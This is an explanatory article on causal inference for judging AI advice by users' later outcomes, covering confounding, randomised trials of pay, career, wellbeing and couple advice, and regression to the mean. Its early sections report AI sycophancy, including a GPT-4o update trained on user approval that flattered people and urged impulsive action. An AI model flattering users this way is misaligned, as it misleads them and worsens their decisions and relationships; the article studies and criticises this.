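# Did the AI's advice cause the good result? Confounding when advice is judged by what happens in users' lives

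## What it means for advice to have caused a good result

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to negotiate a raise, follows the advice, and gets the raise a month later. The user might have got the raise without the advice if the firm badly wanted to keep them, though they will probably credit the assistant. Employees in that position may also be more likely to ask for advice. Working out how much the advice contributed to the result is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates the effect of one thing on another from other reasons the two occur together.

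Anyone who wants to grade the assistant faces the same problem. Its developer could ask users some weeks later what happened and count the raises. This is outcome-validated feedback, which means judging an adviser by what later happened to the person advised, regardless of how the advice looked at the time. The developer could also train the assistant on those results, and there would be plenty of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) estimates that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings.

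### Why later results look better than ratings

Developers already collect another kind of feedback, on whether users like an answer when they read it. Its main weakness is that people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards used to train it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the clicks and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. Tests on a small number of users had not raised concerns, because those users liked the model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

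Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how it affects people seeking personal advice. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. They were randomly assigned either a sycophantic model or one that could disagree with them. Those who got the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The experiment measured stated intentions and did not track what happened to the relationships. Still, training on those ratings would push a model towards the advice that made people less willing to make up.

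Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four different sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss a policy question or to get comments on an email they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Extra flattery did not raise ratings above those of the version with no special instructions, so approval did not simply rise with sycophancy. Despite the differences in ratings, the finished emails were about equally good whichever version had commented on them.

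People's opinions of advice also change over time. In the trial that *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes, participants often revised their first ratings of an AI's answers after acting on those answers. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that ratings from a single session carry little information about delayed harms such as regret or over-reliance, so evaluators should track what happens to users afterwards.

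*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that people need to see results to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Students discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them, and that always argued for a wrong answer on the fifth. Among students who had seen the correct answer after each question, the adviser with the good record persuaded 67% on the fifth question and the one with the bad record persuaded 21%. Among students who had not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

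In that experiment, the adviser's answers could be checked against an answer key. A pay negotiation has no answer key, and a raise is much weaker evidence of good advice, because someone can get a raise after useless advice or be refused one after excellent advice. Judging advice by raises requires assuming that the people being compared would have done equally well if they had all received the same advice, or none, and this assumption is often false.

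### Two possible results for each person

Statisticians make the assumption precise by defining two possible results for each person. Let Y(1) be what happens to someone who gets the advice, and Y(0) what happens to that same person, in the same month and with the same boss, without it. Each equals 1 for a raise and 0 for no raise. The effect of the advice on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the advice caused the raise, 0 if the person would have got a raise in both cases or in neither, and −1 if the advice prevented a raise.

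The user at the start took the advice and got the raise, so Y(1) = 1. Y(0) is the counterfactual, the result that would have followed without the advice, and nobody will ever see it. Trying again next year without advice would not reveal it, because by then the budget is different and the user already knows what the assistant said. (The counterfactual can also be different advice, from another assistant or a friend. What matters is to settle which alternative is meant.)

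Since one of the two results is always missing, researchers estimate the average effect of the advice instead of its effect on each person. They fill in the missing results using those of other people, called the comparison group. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the comparison group's average result matches what the advised people's average would have been without the advice.

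### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about negotiating pay and 1,000 do not. Some are in a strong position at work, perhaps because they are hard to replace, and 60% of them would get a raise without any advice. The rest are in a weak position, and 20% of them would get a raise without advice. People in a strong position are more likely to think a raise is possible, so they are more likely to ask the assistant. Of the people who ask, 700 are in a strong position, compared with 300 of those who do not. The advice adds 2 percentage points to anyone's chance of a raise.

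| | Strong position | Weak position | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, with advice | 434 of 700 (62%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 500 raises (50%) |
| The same people, had they had no advice | 420 of 700 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 480 raises (48%) |
| Did not ask | 180 of 300 (60%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 320 raises (32%) |

Half the askers get a raise, compared with 32% of the others. Someone who sees only those two figures will conclude that the advice adds 18 percentage points to the chance of a raise. The middle row, which we have only because the example is invented, shows that it actually adds 2. The other 16 points come from the askers being better placed to begin with.

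This split holds in general, and the derivation takes one step. Write E[Y(1) | asked] for the average of Y(1) among people who asked, and so on. The observed difference is

E[Y(1) | asked] − E[Y(0) | did not ask].

Now subtract and add the missing quantity, E[Y(0) | asked], which is the rate at which the askers would have got raises without advice. The total does not change, but it now falls into two parts:

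(E[Y(1) | asked] − E[Y(0) | asked]) + (E[Y(0) | asked] − E[Y(0) | did not ask]).

The first bracket is the effect of the advice on the people who got it. The second is selection bias, the difference between the two groups that would exist even if the advice did nothing. The observed difference is the sum of the two, an identity that appears in textbook chapters such as *Selection Problem*. With the numbers above, 50 − 32 = (50 − 48) + (48 − 32), or 18 = 2 + 16.

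Position at work causes the bias here. It is a confounder, meaning something that influences both whether a person gets the advice and how things turn out. It would mislead a developer comparing two assistants just as easily. Suppose two assistants give word-for-word the same advice, but 70% of the first one's users are in a strong position at work and only 30% of the second one's are. If 50% of the first assistant's users get raises and 34% of the second's do, the first will appear better by 16 percentage points even though the advice is identical.

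Comparing askers with non-askers in similar positions gives the correct effect, 2 points. The rates are 62% and 60% among people in strong positions, and 22% and 20% among those in weak ones. But this comparison requires a record of each person's position. Without it, we can only compare the overall rates, 50% for askers and 32% for non-askers.

An adjustment that looks correct can still leave most of the bias in place if the records are rough. For example, if the records put one person in five in the wrong category at random, comparing people within the recorded categories still gives a difference of about 12.9 points.

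People who ask about pay seem to differ from those who don't. OpenAI compared groups of occupations and found that questions about wages were more common where pay within the occupation varied more (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match) and where typical pay was higher (0.44). A developer could record occupation and allow for it, but would find it harder to record that a user's manager had already put the raise in next year's budget. The textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* stresses that a statistical model cannot remove selection bias on its own. The developer also needs to know how people came to get the advice.

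### Letting chance decide

The strength of a randomised trial is that chance decides who gets the advice. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the 2,000 people in the example, 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak. Because the toss is unrelated to anyone's position, each group will have about 500 strong and 500 weak members, and about 40% of either group would get a raise without advice. With the advice, one group's rate rises to 42%. The selection bias is now 40 − 40 = 0, and the observed difference is the 2 points that the advice adds, provided that everyone who is offered it uses it. The toss is also unrelated to ambition, the manager's mood and the unrecorded budget decision, so the trial balances those on average too, even if nobody measures or thinks of them.

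A real trial of pay advice came out much like the invented example. For *Pushing the Envelope*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) worked with levels.fyi, a company that publishes pay data for technology jobs and sells one-to-one negotiation coaching for $1,250 or more. Customers rated the coaching highly, and many praised it for raising their pay. The researchers recruited job seekers on the page that sells the coaching and offered it to a random half of them for $250. People shopping for a negotiation coach were mostly going to negotiate even without the discount. Among those who didn't get it, 75.5% tried to negotiate a job offer, compared with 53.7% in a broader sample of the company's users.

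The discount raised the share who took the coaching from 12.2% to 36.2%, but it raised the share who tried to negotiate by only 1.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So well over nine in ten of the extra customers would apparently have negotiated without a coach. In a plain comparison, coached clients' pay rose by 2.21 percentage points more than other people's, but Cullen and colleagues warn that other differences between the two groups may explain this. In their randomised experiment, the discount raised the share who got a better offer by an estimated 1.7 points, again indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is imprecise, so coaches may still have helped people bargain better once they had decided to bargain. The estimated effects were larger for women, but also too uncertain to rely on.

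Much cheaper advice did better. In the broader sample, a random half of the job seekers saw one extra screen, which told them that negotiating is common and usually works. The share who negotiated went from 53.7% to 61.0%, and the share who got a better offer from 30.3% to 36.8%. Most of the 117 academic experts whom the researchers polled had expected the coaching to have the larger effect. (The coaching figures are from the June 2025 version of the paper. Cullen and colleagues have since revised it, and the current abstract keeps the encouragement result and leaves the coaching out.)

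A randomised comparison can also show how far a result extends beyond the people who chose to act. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2018) paired "workers" with "firms" in a laboratory and suggested a wage to each worker. In one version, workers could take that wage or bargain for a better one, and if the bargaining failed both sides lost $5. In the other version, everyone had to bargain. Women who chose to bargain mostly gained by it. Making all of them bargain left them worse off on average, because they had already been avoiding the negotiations they would have lost. The results for men were similar. A developer who saw only the volunteers' profits might have wrongly told everyone to negotiate.

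This seems to conflict with the results of the encouragement message, which got more people to negotiate and left them better off. The most likely explanation is that the two groups differed in what they knew beforehand. The laboratory workers knew what they would get if they declined to bargain and what they would lose if bargaining failed. Among the job seekers, 89% had guessed a lower success rate than the one in the message, so many were avoiding negotiations that would have benefited them.

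### Bias and noise

Randomisation removes bias on average, over all the ways the coin might fall. In any single trial one group may still get a few more strong people by luck. That error is noise, and more data shrinks it. With 1,000 people in each group, a trial of the invented advice would estimate the effect at 2 points with a margin of roughly 4 either way, too wide to show that the advice works at all. With 100,000 in each group the margin falls below half a point. (How many people a real trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is looking for.)

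Selection bias does not shrink as the sample grows. If 100,000 people ask and 100,000 do not, with the same proportions of strong and weak in each group as before, the comparison still gives 18 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point, but this is a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. This should worry AI developers in particular, because they have enormous numbers of users, and so much data can make a biased comparison look authoritative.

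The bias can also hide a benefit. Suppose the people who ask about pay are mainly those in trouble, so that 300 of the askers are strong and 700 weak, with the proportions reversed among those who do not ask. The advice still adds 2 points, but 34% of the askers get a raise, against 48% of the others. The advice therefore appears to reduce the chance of a raise by 14 points, which is its 2-point benefit minus the 16-point difference that would exist between the groups without it. People in trouble may well be the most likely to seek advice, but bad patches also tend to ease on their own, which can make the advice look better than it is.

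*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week study in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Since the researchers did not assign the amount of use, heavy use may have harmed those people, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

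## Personal advice in a British trial and the choice of comparison group

Most personal advice doesn't lead to a clear result that researchers can record, such as the offer at the end of a pay negotiation, so they often ask people some weeks later how they feel. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, did this in a randomised trial of chatbot advice on health, careers and relationships. The first version of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) covered 2,302 people in Britain who had talked to GPT-4o. A version released in August 2026 covered 6,474 people and added two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

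### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

Participants first filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being. They also chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot.

In eight of the groups, the chatbot advised people on the topic they had picked. These groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete actions or general advice, and whether the chatbot could see the person's details and questionnaire answers. Two settings for each of these three features gave eight combinations. People in the ninth group, the control, talked to a chatbot about their hobbies and interests.

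Participants repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when they also said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the first version, about 95% came back for the follow-up, and there was no sign that dropout differed between groups.

In the first version, 75.6% of the people who got personal advice said they had followed it. They rated the advice about one point higher than people who had not followed it, on a five-point scale of whether it had made them feel better. Without the hobby group for comparison, a developer might well announce that three-quarters of users act on the assistant's advice and feel better because of it.

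Between the first session and the follow-up, roughly 6–8% of the same participants went from below to above the cut-off for depression or anxiety on short screening questionnaires. A critic could have used this to argue that a 20-minute conversation with the chatbot was dangerous.

The hobby group undermines both arguments. Chatbots tend to make suggestions on any subject, and 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In that group too, followers rated the advice about one point higher than non-followers did. The share who crossed the cut-off for depression or anxiety was also similar in the two groups, so the critic would have blamed personal advice for changes that were about as common among people who had talked about hobbies.

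Even with the hobby group as the comparison, the rates of following advice differed by 16 percentage points. The gap was wider in the larger version of the trial. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* that 74.6% to 79.3% of the advised people said they followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. More than 65% of people said they had followed even advice with serious consequences for their lives.

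These figures suggest that chatbots influence what people do, but they don't show by how much. The two groups got different advice, so the gap between them doesn't measure what share of people did something they otherwise wouldn't have. Someone who started walking every evening after the chatbot told them to may have been about to start anyway. To find out how much difference that advice made, the researchers would have had to count evening walks in both groups, including among people who weren't told to walk.

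### What happened to well-being

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score and measured how far each person's score moved from its starting point. Straight after the conversation, the advised people's change was 0.09 points lower than the hobby group's, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.03 lower. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. (Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation of about 1, which would make even the first difference small.)

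The abstract of the first version states that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but this 0.09-point reduction is relative to the hobby group, not to how people felt before the conversation. In the August version, as ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026) describes it, well-being rose in both groups just after the conversation and had returned to its starting level by the follow-up. It rose less in the advice group. The discussion in the first version also describes a temporary boost from the conversations. The 20 minutes of advice therefore raised well-being compared with people's own starting level, but lowered it compared with talking about a more cheerful subject.

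The follow-up result is fairly strong evidence against a sizeable lasting average benefit over the hobby chat, because the interval is narrow and its upper end is only 0.04 points. The larger version found no lasting benefit with any of the three models.

The trial is weaker evidence about whether the advice was any good. The researchers measured general well-being, which may not show whether the advice solved a participant's problem. Someone could fix a sore knee and still score the same on a questionnaire about anxiety and job satisfaction. Someone who wanted to change careers would hardly have had time in two to three weeks to apply for a job, let alone start one. The participants also signed up for a study and then picked a topic, whereas most people ask for advice because something has come up. They had one conversation each, while a regular user may return to the same problem many times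 with an assistant that remembers it.

Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, so they may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Luettgau and colleagues also warn against crediting the advice with the larger rise in well-being among people who followed it, because people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better.

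The chatbots in the trial were also safer than the ones people use at home. A second AI system screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. In the larger version, 73 participants (1.13%) would otherwise have received at least one such reply, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ. The finding that the groups had similar rates of depression and anxiety therefore applies to filtered advice.

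The design also has a gap because everyone talked to a chatbot. Two groups that ended where they started would both have benefited from their conversations if well-being in Britain was falling during those weeks, and both would have been harmed if it was rising. A group that only filled in the questionnaires would have shown how well-being changed without the conversations.

### The same advice with a different comparison

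One result from the trial shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. When the chatbot could see people's personal details, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it could not. Their well-being at follow-up was also 0.05 points higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08). The researchers randomised whether the chatbot could see these details, so it is reasonable to conclude that the details improved the advice, or at least made people feel a little better about it.

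Compared with the hobby group, though, the people who received personalised advice were no better off at follow-up, with an estimated difference of less than 0.001 points. Both findings are correct, because one is about whether to give the chatbot personal details and the other is about whether to have the conversation at all. AI developers routinely make the first kind of comparison when they test one version of an assistant against another. They can learn which version is better this way, but not whether either one does any good.

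Researchers who test advice mostly choose among three kinds of comparison group. People in a no-contact group get nothing from the researchers except the measurements. People in a waiting-list group also get nothing at first, but the researchers promise to give them the advice after the trial. People in an active comparison group spend a similar amount of time on something else, such as the chat about hobbies.

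### A career coach and a questionnaire

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) describes a trial with two comparison groups. The researchers asked 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. A third first talked to "Leon", an AI career coach that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and these conversations lasted about 22 minutes on average. Another third first spent at least 20 minutes writing answers to five questions on similar themes, such as their priorities and what energised them at work. The rest only typed in their goals.

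About two weeks later, participants rated their progress towards their own goals on a seven-point scale. The analysis covered the 323 people who had passed the attention checks and returned for this follow-up. The average rating was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support.

The researchers expressed the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. Leon's users were 0.43 points ahead of the people without support, and the standard deviation was about 1.29, so d = 0.43 ÷ 1.29 = 0.33.

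| Comparison | Difference in progress | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon and no support | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.016 |
| Questionnaire and no support | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| Leon and questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.540 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Leon did significantly better than no support, but not significantly better than the questionnaire. A trial that compared Leon only with no support would have looked like a success for AI coaching. But people who answered the questionnaire's five written questions also did better than those with no support, by an estimated 0.32 compared with Leon's 0.43. That is about three-quarters of Leon's advantage, so much of the benefit may come from spending 20 minutes thinking about one's career.

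The coach may still have been better or worse than the questionnaire. With a little over 100 people in each group, the margin of error on d is about 0.27 either way, so Leon's true advantage over the questionnaire could be as large as 0.35 or negative. Trials with an active comparison group need to be much bigger, because the differences between groups are usually smaller. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.33, and about 2,450 in each group for d = 0.08.

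Schimpf and colleagues argue that Leon added value by making people feel answerable to someone. Leon's users reported feeling more accountable than people who had filled in the questionnaire (d = 0.43), and a statistical analysis linked this feeling to greater progress. But the evidence that Leon increased progress by making people feel accountable is thin. Accountability appeared to explain a difference in progress between Leon and the questionnaire, but the overall difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Progress clearly differed between Leon and no support, but the path through accountability was not significant in that comparison. Feelings of accountability were also not randomly assigned, and people who feel answerable to an app may be inclined to tell it they have made progress.

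Progress is also hard to compare when the goals differ. Leon's users wrote much more specific goals, which scored 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.75 for no support. Someone who planned to "develop professionally" can rate their progress more generously than someone who planned to "finish the certificate by the 30th" and knows how far they have got. This could have hidden some of Leon's benefit.

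Immediately after setting their goals, users were more willing to recommend Leon than the questionnaire (d = 0.52), but two weeks later the difference was no longer significant. As with the pay coaching, users' enthusiasm was a poor guide to how much better off they were than they would have been with a simpler alternative.

An active comparison can also show a difference in the other direction. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which Soh and colleagues had people reflect on their careers, either with an AI agent running on GPT-4o or in an online journal. Both groups went through the same four activities, from choosing a goal to imagining their future selves. The paper reports that the AI group ended up less committed to their career plans than the journal group. Whether that is bad depends on the plans, since talking someone out of an unsuitable career would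 also lower their commitment.

### Waiting lists and expectations

Trials of mental-health apps have produced more encouraging results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie talks with students about how they are doing and suggests short exercises. The researchers randomly gave half of 486 students at three American institutions access to the app and told them to use it at least twice a week. The others carried on with the support their college already offered. The trial's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) reproduces, calls this second group a waiting-list control. Students with the app reported benefits, mainly in positive feelings. Zijtregtop's *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* reports that a trial of an AI-powered app in Mexico also suggests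 that a phone app can produce lasting improvements in psychological well-being.

A waiting list deals with several problems with before-and-after comparisons. Both groups live through the same exams and weather. If students sign up during a bad week and would have recovered anyway, those on the waiting list recover too. The Flourish researchers also wanted to know whether the app raised well-being or protected students from a decline over the term, and they could only tell these apart by following students who did not have it. The British trial lacks this comparison.

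A waiting list doesn't remove expectation effects, which are changes caused by believing that one is getting help. A student may feel more hopeful just from receiving an app designed to improve well-being, and may then sleep better or go out more. Or the student may feel no different but give slightly higher scores because those seem to be expected. Drug trials handle this with a dummy pill, which gives both groups the same reason to expect an improvement. A waiting list can't do this, because participants know whether they have the app.

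For example, suppose that students' well-being rises by 3 points on a 100-point scale over six weeks without any app, that expecting to benefit adds 2 points, and that the app's advice adds 1. Students with the app gain 6 points and students on the waiting list gain 3, so the trial finds a benefit of 3 points. Even if randomisation worked perfectly, 2 of those 3 points come from expectation, and any app that students believed in as much would have produced them. If the comparison group had used such an app, they would have gained 5 points and the trial would have found a benefit of 1.

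Waiting can make the difference even larger, because people who expect help in six weeks may put off looking for it elsewhere. If the students on the waiting list lose 1 of their 3 points this way, the app will appear to add 4.

A comparison with people who know they are going without an app can't rule out that the benefits of Flourish or the Mexican app came from expectations, though none of this shows that they did. That may not matter to a college deciding whether to buy an app, provided that students really do feel better, because the hope is part of what it is buying. But it should matter a great deal to a developer who wants to know which advice works, because training on such results would reward an assistant for sounding as if it will help.

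An active comparison removes expectation effects only if both groups expect to benefit equally, which is hard to arrange. People who spend 20 minutes on their hobbies have less reason to expect their lives to change than people who spend 20 minutes on their marriage, and people probably expect less from a written questionnaire than from a personal coach. Any remaining expectation effect would most likely have favoured the AI's advice in both trials, so it is unlikely to explain why neither trial found a clear benefit over the active comparison.

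Researchers can also reduce the problem by measuring decisions that have real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants make a real donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. From the ratings alone, one would have expected the AI to have the most influence.

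That experiment included a human adviser, the realistic alternative to a chatbot for many everyday questions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have no AI to ask, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Of these users, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. Those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others and met more people face to face. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they had started using AI again.

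Participants reported their own loneliness and knew how long they had gone without AI, so expectations could have influenced their answers here too. But their written comments suggest a simple explanation: they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from the AI. A trial that compares an assistant's advice with no advice would miss this drawback, because in ordinary life a person without the assistant may well call a friend.

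## A repaired relationship and what would have happened without advice

People tend to ask an assistant or a friend for relationship advice when things are going badly, such as after a shouting match or a week of silence. That timing can make useless advice look helpful, because a better month often follows an unusually bad one, whatever anyone advises.

### A gain of 8 points with no advice

Suppose a large group of people rate their relationships from 0 to 100 every month. The average is always 70, the scores are equally spread out each month, and the correlation between one month's scores and the next month's is 0.6. Someone asks an assistant for help in a month when they score 50. The best prediction of their next score is

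70 + 0.6 × (50 − 70) = 58.

The formula keeps 60% of the person's 20-point distance from the average, so people who ask at 50 will gain 8 points on average even if the assistant's advice does nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad or good measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

It happens because each score has a lasting part, which reflects how the couple generally get on, and a passing part, such as an argument about money or a bad night's sleep before the questionnaire. Some people who score 50 have poor relationships, and others have ordinary relationships and are having a bad month. If the passing parts are unrelated from month to month, a correlation of 0.6 means that on average 12 of the 20 missing points are lasting and 8 are passing. Next month's passing part will average zero, so those 8 points come back. (This is only an average,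 and a particular person could easily drop to 45 or jump to 75.)

The same arithmetic applies to happy couples. People who score 90 when they ask for advice will average 82 a month later, so an assistant whose advice had no effect would seem to harm them.

Regression to the mean is different from recovery. In the example, the relationships of people who go from 50 to 58 haven't really got better, because their lasting level averaged 58 all along. In a recovery, the lasting level rises, perhaps because a baby starts sleeping through the night or one partner leaves a job they hated. Both look like effects of the advice in a before-and-after comparison.

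A second measurement before the advice helps to separate regression to the mean from recovery. Suppose people who score 50 in January answer again in February, before getting advice, and regression alone raises their average to 58. If they don't recover and the advice is useless, their March average will also be 58. Measuring change from February therefore removes the regression. But a rise after February could come from recovery or from the advice, so the developer still needs a comparison group.

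### Couples on waiting lists

Many trials of couple therapy have a waiting-list group, which makes them a good test of how much people improve without help. *Meta-analysis of couple therapy* (2020) combined 58 studies covering 2,092 couples. Relationship satisfaction rose by 1.12 standard deviations among couples who had therapy and by 0.12 among those on waiting lists. The waiting-list rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.29).

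So distressed couples barely improve while they wait, and the invented example would be a bad guide to them. If the standard deviation in that example is 16 points, the 8-point gain is half a standard deviation, about four times what the waiting couples gained. Many couples who seek therapy have probably been unhappy for a long time. If so, their low scores mostly reflect lasting unhappiness and would rise little on their own.

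Couples who seek help may also still be getting worse, which would offset some of the regression to the mean. Owen, Rhoades and colleagues (2019), in *Treatment-as-Usual for Couples*, followed 87 military couples who started therapy during a three-year study with six assessments. Before therapy, the couples were becoming less satisfied, communicating worse and moving closer to divorce. After they started, all three measures levelled off, but on average they didn't improve.

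All 87 couples had therapy, so their scores alone can't show how therapy affected their satisfaction. Suppose a couple's satisfaction falls from 70 to 65 to 60, they start therapy, and it stays at 60 for the next two assessments. If it would have stayed at 60 without therapy, therapy had no effect. If it would have fallen to 50, therapy kept it 10 points higher, and if it would have risen to 64, therapy kept it 4 points lower.

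Barton, Lavner and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectories of relationship and individual functioning among waitlisted couples*, followed 221 couples who had signed up for an online relationship programme and agreed not to seek other help during a six-month wait. In contrast with earlier findings, on average these couples became more satisfied, less distressed and less angry, though most were still unhappy with the relationship at the end.

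The University of Illinois paper *Do distressed, help-seeking couples improve on their own?* also found large differences around the average. A few couples improved a great deal during the wait, and others got much worse. Any advice would have looked excellent if given to the couples who improved, and even good advice might have looked like a failure if given to those who got worse.

Barton suggests that deciding to get help may have started some of the improvement. Both partners had to sign up, so they had at least talked about their problems and agreed to do something about them. Someone who consults a chatbot alone hasn't taken that step with their partner, which is one reason not to apply these couples' results to AI users.

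The size of the improvement also depends on what researchers measure. *OurRelationship* is an online programme that Doss and colleagues tested by randomly assigning 300 distressed couples to start it immediately or wait. *Comparing the OurRelationship Program and Bibliotherapy for Parents Experiencing Couple Distress* gives the changes in each group, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Improvement with the programme | Improvement while waiting |
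|---|---|---|
| Relationship satisfaction | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Quality of life | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The difference between the groups in satisfaction was 0.69, so crediting the programme with the whole improvement would overstate its effect by about 40%. For quality of life, it would overstate the effect roughly fourfold. No single allowance for natural improvement would have been right for all three measures, even though they came from the same couples over the same period.

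A developer therefore has to measure what happens to its own users without advice, rather than assume that they would have stayed the same or recovered. People who ask a chatbot about a recent argument may well recover much more on their own than couples who sign up for therapy.

It also helps to measure this separately for people who start at different levels. *Meta-analysis of couple therapy* found that couples who were more distressed before therapy gained more. Therapy might help these couples most, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. In the invented example, people who ask at 40 gain 12 points without advice, while people who ask at 60 gain only 4. Comparing treated couples with waiting couples who started at the same level would separate the two explanations.

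### Two people and one result

A relationship also depends on a second person, who may have had advice from a sister or another chatbot, or may just have calmed down. Suppose two partners will make up if at least one of them apologises, and each will apologise only if advised to. Both get that advice, both apologise, and they make up. If the first partner hadn't been advised, the second would still have apologised, so the advice to the first partner made no difference. The same is true of the advice to the second. But if neither had been advised, they wouldn't have made up.

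Now suppose they will make up only if both apologise. Each adviser can then truthfully claim that the couple would not have made up without their advice. A developer that adds up the effects of the two pieces of advice will count two reconciliations where there was one.

Statisticians call it interference when one person's result depends on the advice another person gets. A randomised trial can still estimate the average effect of advising one partner, given whatever advice the other partners are getting at the time. That average could change once many of the other partners are also asking an assistant. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning couples to have both partners advised, only one, or neither.

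The partners may also disagree about how things turned out, so an assistant that hears from only one of them may record a success that the other didn't experience. *Improved couple satisfaction and communication with marriage and relationship programs* includes a German study of a two-day course for 32 distressed couples. Satisfaction and communication improved for the soldiers who attended but not for their partners.

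Averaging two partners' scores can hide one partner's distress. In an example from the University of Oregon's teaching notes, *Section V*, partners score 85 and 110 on the DAS, a standard relationship questionnaire. Their average of 97.5 is almost normal, although one of them is clearly distressed. The notes add that someone who goes from 75 to 85 during therapy has improved but is still in the distressed range. *Post‐Therapy Trajectories Following Brief Systemic Couple Therapy for Parents* reports that only about 40% of couples reach the satisfaction levels of people outside therapy, so a developer's success rate would depend heavily on whether it counted improved relationships or repaired ones.

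A repaired relationship may not be the right goal. If someone's partner is violent, the best result may be that they leave safely. A developer that counted how many couples were still together would record good advice to leave as a failure, and training on that count would push the assistant towards telling people to stay. *Methodological issues in marital therapy* (Whisman, Jacobson and colleagues) argues that researchers need to assess each person's quality of life, not only the marriage. Quality of life is a better measure, though it may still count against good advice if the follow-up comes during the first miserable months after a separation.

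Separations can also distort the average. If eight couples score 70 and two score 30, the average is 62. If the two unhappy couples split up and stop answering the questionnaire, the average rises to 70 even though no relationship has improved.

### Flattering advice about real conflicts

The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues avoid several of these problems by randomising the style of the advice and measuring its effect immediately. In the live-chat experiment, each participant recalled a real conflict that resembled one of four examples, then had an eight-round conversation about it. Cheng and colleagues chose situations that were ambiguous, so that people's views could change, and fairly low-stakes, to avoid causing distress. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models, while the other model was set up to disapprove of them.

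Afterwards, participants answered on seven-point scales. Sycophancy raised their conviction of being in the right by 1.04 points (the 25% given earlier) and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49 points (the 10%). The interval for the second difference ran from 0.22 to 0.75 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Some participants had probably cooled down since the conflict, but random assignment keeps that from biasing the comparison.

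In two other experiments, 1,605 people each imagined being a person in a dispute from the online forum Reddit and read a single reply. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. A sycophantic reply lowered willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other, compared with 10% in the live chat. People may be easier to sway about a stranger's dispute than about their own.

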